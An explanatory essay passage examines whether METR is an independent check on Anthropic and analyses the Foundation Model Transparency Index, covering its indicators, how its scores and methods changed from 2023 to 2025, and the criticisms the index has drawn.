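*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR falls short. METR has too few staff, and it acknowledges that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom share a research centre with METR. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR reported that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. That report is some evidence that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions, but it doesn't address Anthropic's power to withdraw METR's authority.

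Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. A bank supervisor has legal powers, and the bank can't end an inspection just because it dislikes the findings. METR can tell the public that it thinks a threshold has been crossed and whether a redaction hides the reason, but it can't make Anthropic delay a model, and SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to give it access again.

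## Scoring companies: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

METR's reports reveal a good deal about Anthropic, but readers can't use them to compare the company with a dozen rivals. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere have tried to make that comparison with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company from 0 to 100 on what it tells the public about its most important model. No law requires companies to take part.

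### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) breaks transparency down into 100 indicators, each a fact that a company has either published or not. In this first edition, 32 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing. Another 33 concern the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks, and 35 concern its release and use. A company's score is the number of these facts it has published.

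One indicator covers a model's capabilities. At first, a company could earn the point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tightened this criterion because they judged that it rewarded useless answers such as "text generation". A company now has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for in the later stages of development. "Writing Python code and solving mathematics problems" might qualify if the company says that it trained the model for those tasks. Seven of 13 companies earned the point under the new criterion.

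Another indicator covers how much energy the company used to build the model. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, reported in 2024 that it used 812 megawatt-hours. Since 2025, a company that rents its computers can also earn the point by saying that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier it depends on. This is fair to companies, which can't publish what they don't know, but readers then don't learn how much energy the model took.

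### Three editions and three methods

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest | 54 (Meta) | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, scored together) | 95 (IBM) |
| Lowest | 12 (Amazon) | 33 (Adept) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | The companies for 7, the researchers for 6 |
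| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for what each company had published. In 2024 they asked companies to report on all 100 indicators themselves, then published the answers (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). The indicators and the standard for a point stayed the same. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points.

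Without that information the average would have been about 44, so the new method explains roughly two thirds of the rise from 37 to 58. The rise was still real, because the information is now public, but most of it happened because companies were asked to disclose more. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the first model card for its main model during the process and went from 25 points to 75, while OpenAI gained one point.

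The 2025 edition also changed the questions. The researchers added subjects such as synthetic data and government use, and made several indicators stricter. They made others easier, for example by asking for a company's five largest data sources of each kind instead of all of them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers used public sources to write reports for six of the others, including Anthropic and xAI.

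The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and the journal article by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) publishes that same edition. The edition's scores cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

### How much of the fall is real

Stanford announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The average score was 17 points lower than in the previous edition, but the two editions scored different sets of companies, with nine in common.

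| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic* | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral* | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

*\* The company wrote its own report in 2024, and the researchers wrote it in 2025.*

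These nine companies lost about 6 points on average. The other 11 points of the fall come from the change in which companies were scored. The five that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged between 21 and 22. The index can't show whether the newcomers had become less open, because nobody had scored them before.

Even the 6 points reflect changes in both the companies' conduct and the scoring method. The share of available points that companies earned on capabilities fell from 89% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, though 12 of the 13 companies still published capability test results. Much of the drop came from the stricter rule on describing capabilities and a new question about how far the test questions overlap with the training data, which no company answered adequately.

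Mistral and Anthropic also lost the chance to volunteer new facts when they stopped writing their own reports. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times, scores fell by only 2 points on average. That average is also sensitive to which companies are included, since without IBM the fall is 7 points. With so few companies, no average reliably measures the trend.

The cleanest comparison uses the nine indicators that never changed. Wan and colleagues compared the same companies' answers to these over time, but they give examples rather than a count. AI21 Labs disclosed that it trained its 2024 model on 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft as its computing provider. Anyone could download Mistral's previous main model, but its new one was closed.

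One of the examples is less convincing. Meta gave the type of chip it used in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it also gave the number of chips, 16,000, and in 2025 it instead gave the total computing time, 7.38 million hours. Wan and colleagues list this as a partial step back, but total hours are more useful than the number of chips for estimating electricity use.

There is therefore good evidence that some leading companies, especially Meta, OpenAI and Mistral, now disclose less about their main models. For example, Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. The evidence does not show that transparency across the industry fell by anything close to 17 points.

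### What companies keep to themselves

The results by subject are more informative than the averages. In 2025, companies earned the smallest share of points for these:

- the size, languages and content of the training data (15%)
- how much and for what people use the model (25%)
- the computing used to build it (26%)
- who its users are and which products rely on it (29%)
- how the company acquired its data (31%)

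Companies earned 69% of the points for information about releases and for their rules on acceptable use. Every company published its terms of use, which protect it in court, and a change log, which its customers need. But ten of the 13 published none of the main facts about environmental impact. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and only IBM ($10 million) and Writer ($7–8 million) disclosed what their models cost.

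Wan and colleagues recognise that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage companies from disclosing information about their data and computing. They still conclude that much depends on a company's own choice, because IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM's score shows that a large company can answer these questions. But its $10 million model, like those of the small projects that first filled in the EU template, probably contains fewer secrets than a frontier model.

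Some of these scores should be higher now because the EU requires companies to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues matched their data questions to the EU template and expected to see the effect in a 2026 edition.

Developers that release their models' weights have averaged higher than closed developers in every edition. In 2023 they earned 53% of the points for disclosing what goes into a model, against 9% for closed developers. In 2025 the five open developers averaged 50 points overall and the eight closed ones 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that lead. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, scored 32, 31 and 26. The open developers' median was therefore 32, below the closed developers' median of 37. Whether a company releases its weights is a poor guide to whether it will disclose anything else.

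A company's customers may matter more. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks and can ask about them before it signs a contract, whereas a person using a free chatbot has no such leverage. Some companies told the researchers in 2024 that they were taking part because customers had asked how transparent their products were.

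### One point each

EleutherAI published the most detailed criticism, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023), on its blog within days of the index's first edition. The post argues that transparency is a means to ends such as accountability or reproducible science, and that a total score doesn't reflect the purpose of each disclosure.

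Their best example is GPT-4. OpenAI had openly refused to reveal the model's size, hardware, data or training method, and it still scored 48. BLOOMZ, a research model whose makers had released both weights and data, scored 53. The critics calculated that access to the weights and the data, which they consider the most basic matters of all, was worth 3 points out of 100. Many of the other points rewarded things that only a commercial service would have, such as a procedure for users to appeal against a ban. (Some of the critics had worked on BLOOMZ or had ties to institutions that did. By their own count it deserved 85.)

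The researchers replied that a developer who releases weights earns points on six indicators, including those for a change log and for outside access to the model. The critics answered that OpenAI had earned five of those six points for GPT-4 without releasing its weights. The critics are right on this point, because the release itself adds only one point.

Bommasani and colleagues conceded in the first edition that yes-or-no scoring hides differences, since a company gets one point whether it barely qualifies or explains everything, and zero whether it falls just short or says nothing. To reduce this problem, they split complicated subjects into several simple indicators. But a subject's weight then depends on how many indicators it has. The 2025 edition has nine on computing and four on capabilities, so computing counts more than twice as much, regardless of which matters more to the reader.

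The total score can mislead a reader with a specific purpose. Writer outscored AI21 Labs by 72 to 66 in 2025, but an illustrator who wants to know where a developer got its data should prefer AI21 Labs, which earned 92% of the points on data acquisition against Writer's 58%. A campaigner concerned about energy use should prefer Writer, which earned every point on computing while AI21 Labs earned 22%. The researchers publish the result and their reasoning for every indicator, so both readers can find what they need there instead of relying on the total.

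### Taking companies at their word

Like the grades for the EU summaries, a point shows only that a company gave a sufficiently specific answer, not that the answer is true. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them in 2025, which shows that they applied the rules consistently. But they could not inspect IBM's accounts to check whether its model cost $10 million. The EleutherAI critique notes that outsiders cannot verify many of a developer's claims without the weights and training data. Anyone can check some indicators, such as whether a change log exists, but those tend to be the ones that most companies already meet.

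Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Since 2024, companies have helped choose which model to enter, and the researchers can't confirm that it is the most important one, so a company could enter its most transparent model instead. They also describe their early scoring as generous, because they usually rounded half points up and gave a point to a company that explicitly said it did not share the information.

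The Foundation Model Transparency Index relies on public statements so that anyone can repeat the scoring. For the same reason, it ignores what companies tell regulators or customers in private, though the researchers accept that such disclosure can be valuable. The rule that a company must state even obvious facts serves the same purpose, but it can produce odd results. BLOOMZ lost points because its developers did not say how they handled users' data, although people download the model and run it themselves. The researchers told the critics that BLOOMZ would have earned the points if the project had stated that it did not store or sell such data.

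### When the score becomes the target

The critics also cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful when people aim for it. They expected companies to hire staff to write documents that met every criterion without informing anyone, and called the index a "mostly pay-to-win game" that would favour the largest firms.

Companies can raise their scores by putting effort into reporting. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers had to write averaged 25. The first group also scored higher on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released weights, but the gap was much smaller (4.6 points to 3.5). Companies could also respond to their first scores with clarifications and new facts, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

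The prediction about large firms has held up less well. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta could easily afford the staff, but they scored between 31 and 41, well behind Writer and AI21 Labs. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a very high one.

IBM most clearly wrote for the score. Nearly all its answers copied the format of the researchers' sample answers. (The Stanford institute that houses the index has a partnership with IBM, which the researchers disclose and say did not affect the scoring.) But IBM also earned points on six indicators that no other company met. Aiming for a point does the public some good if a company has to reveal its data sources to earn it, but does harm if the company can earn it with empty text.

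The researchers quote Goodhart's law, and they responded to it in 2025 by asking companies for more specific facts. They want the index to change companies' behaviour as well as measure it, so they want companies to aim for a high score. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) also set a second aim, which was to show whether companies become more or less transparent over time. The two aims conflict, because tougher questions make the score harder to game but impossible to compare with the previous year's.

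A partial solution would be to score each new set of reports under both the new and old rules. Companies could game the old-rules score more easily, but it would have shown how much of the 2025 drop in scores came from changes in the companies' transparency rather than changes in the questions.
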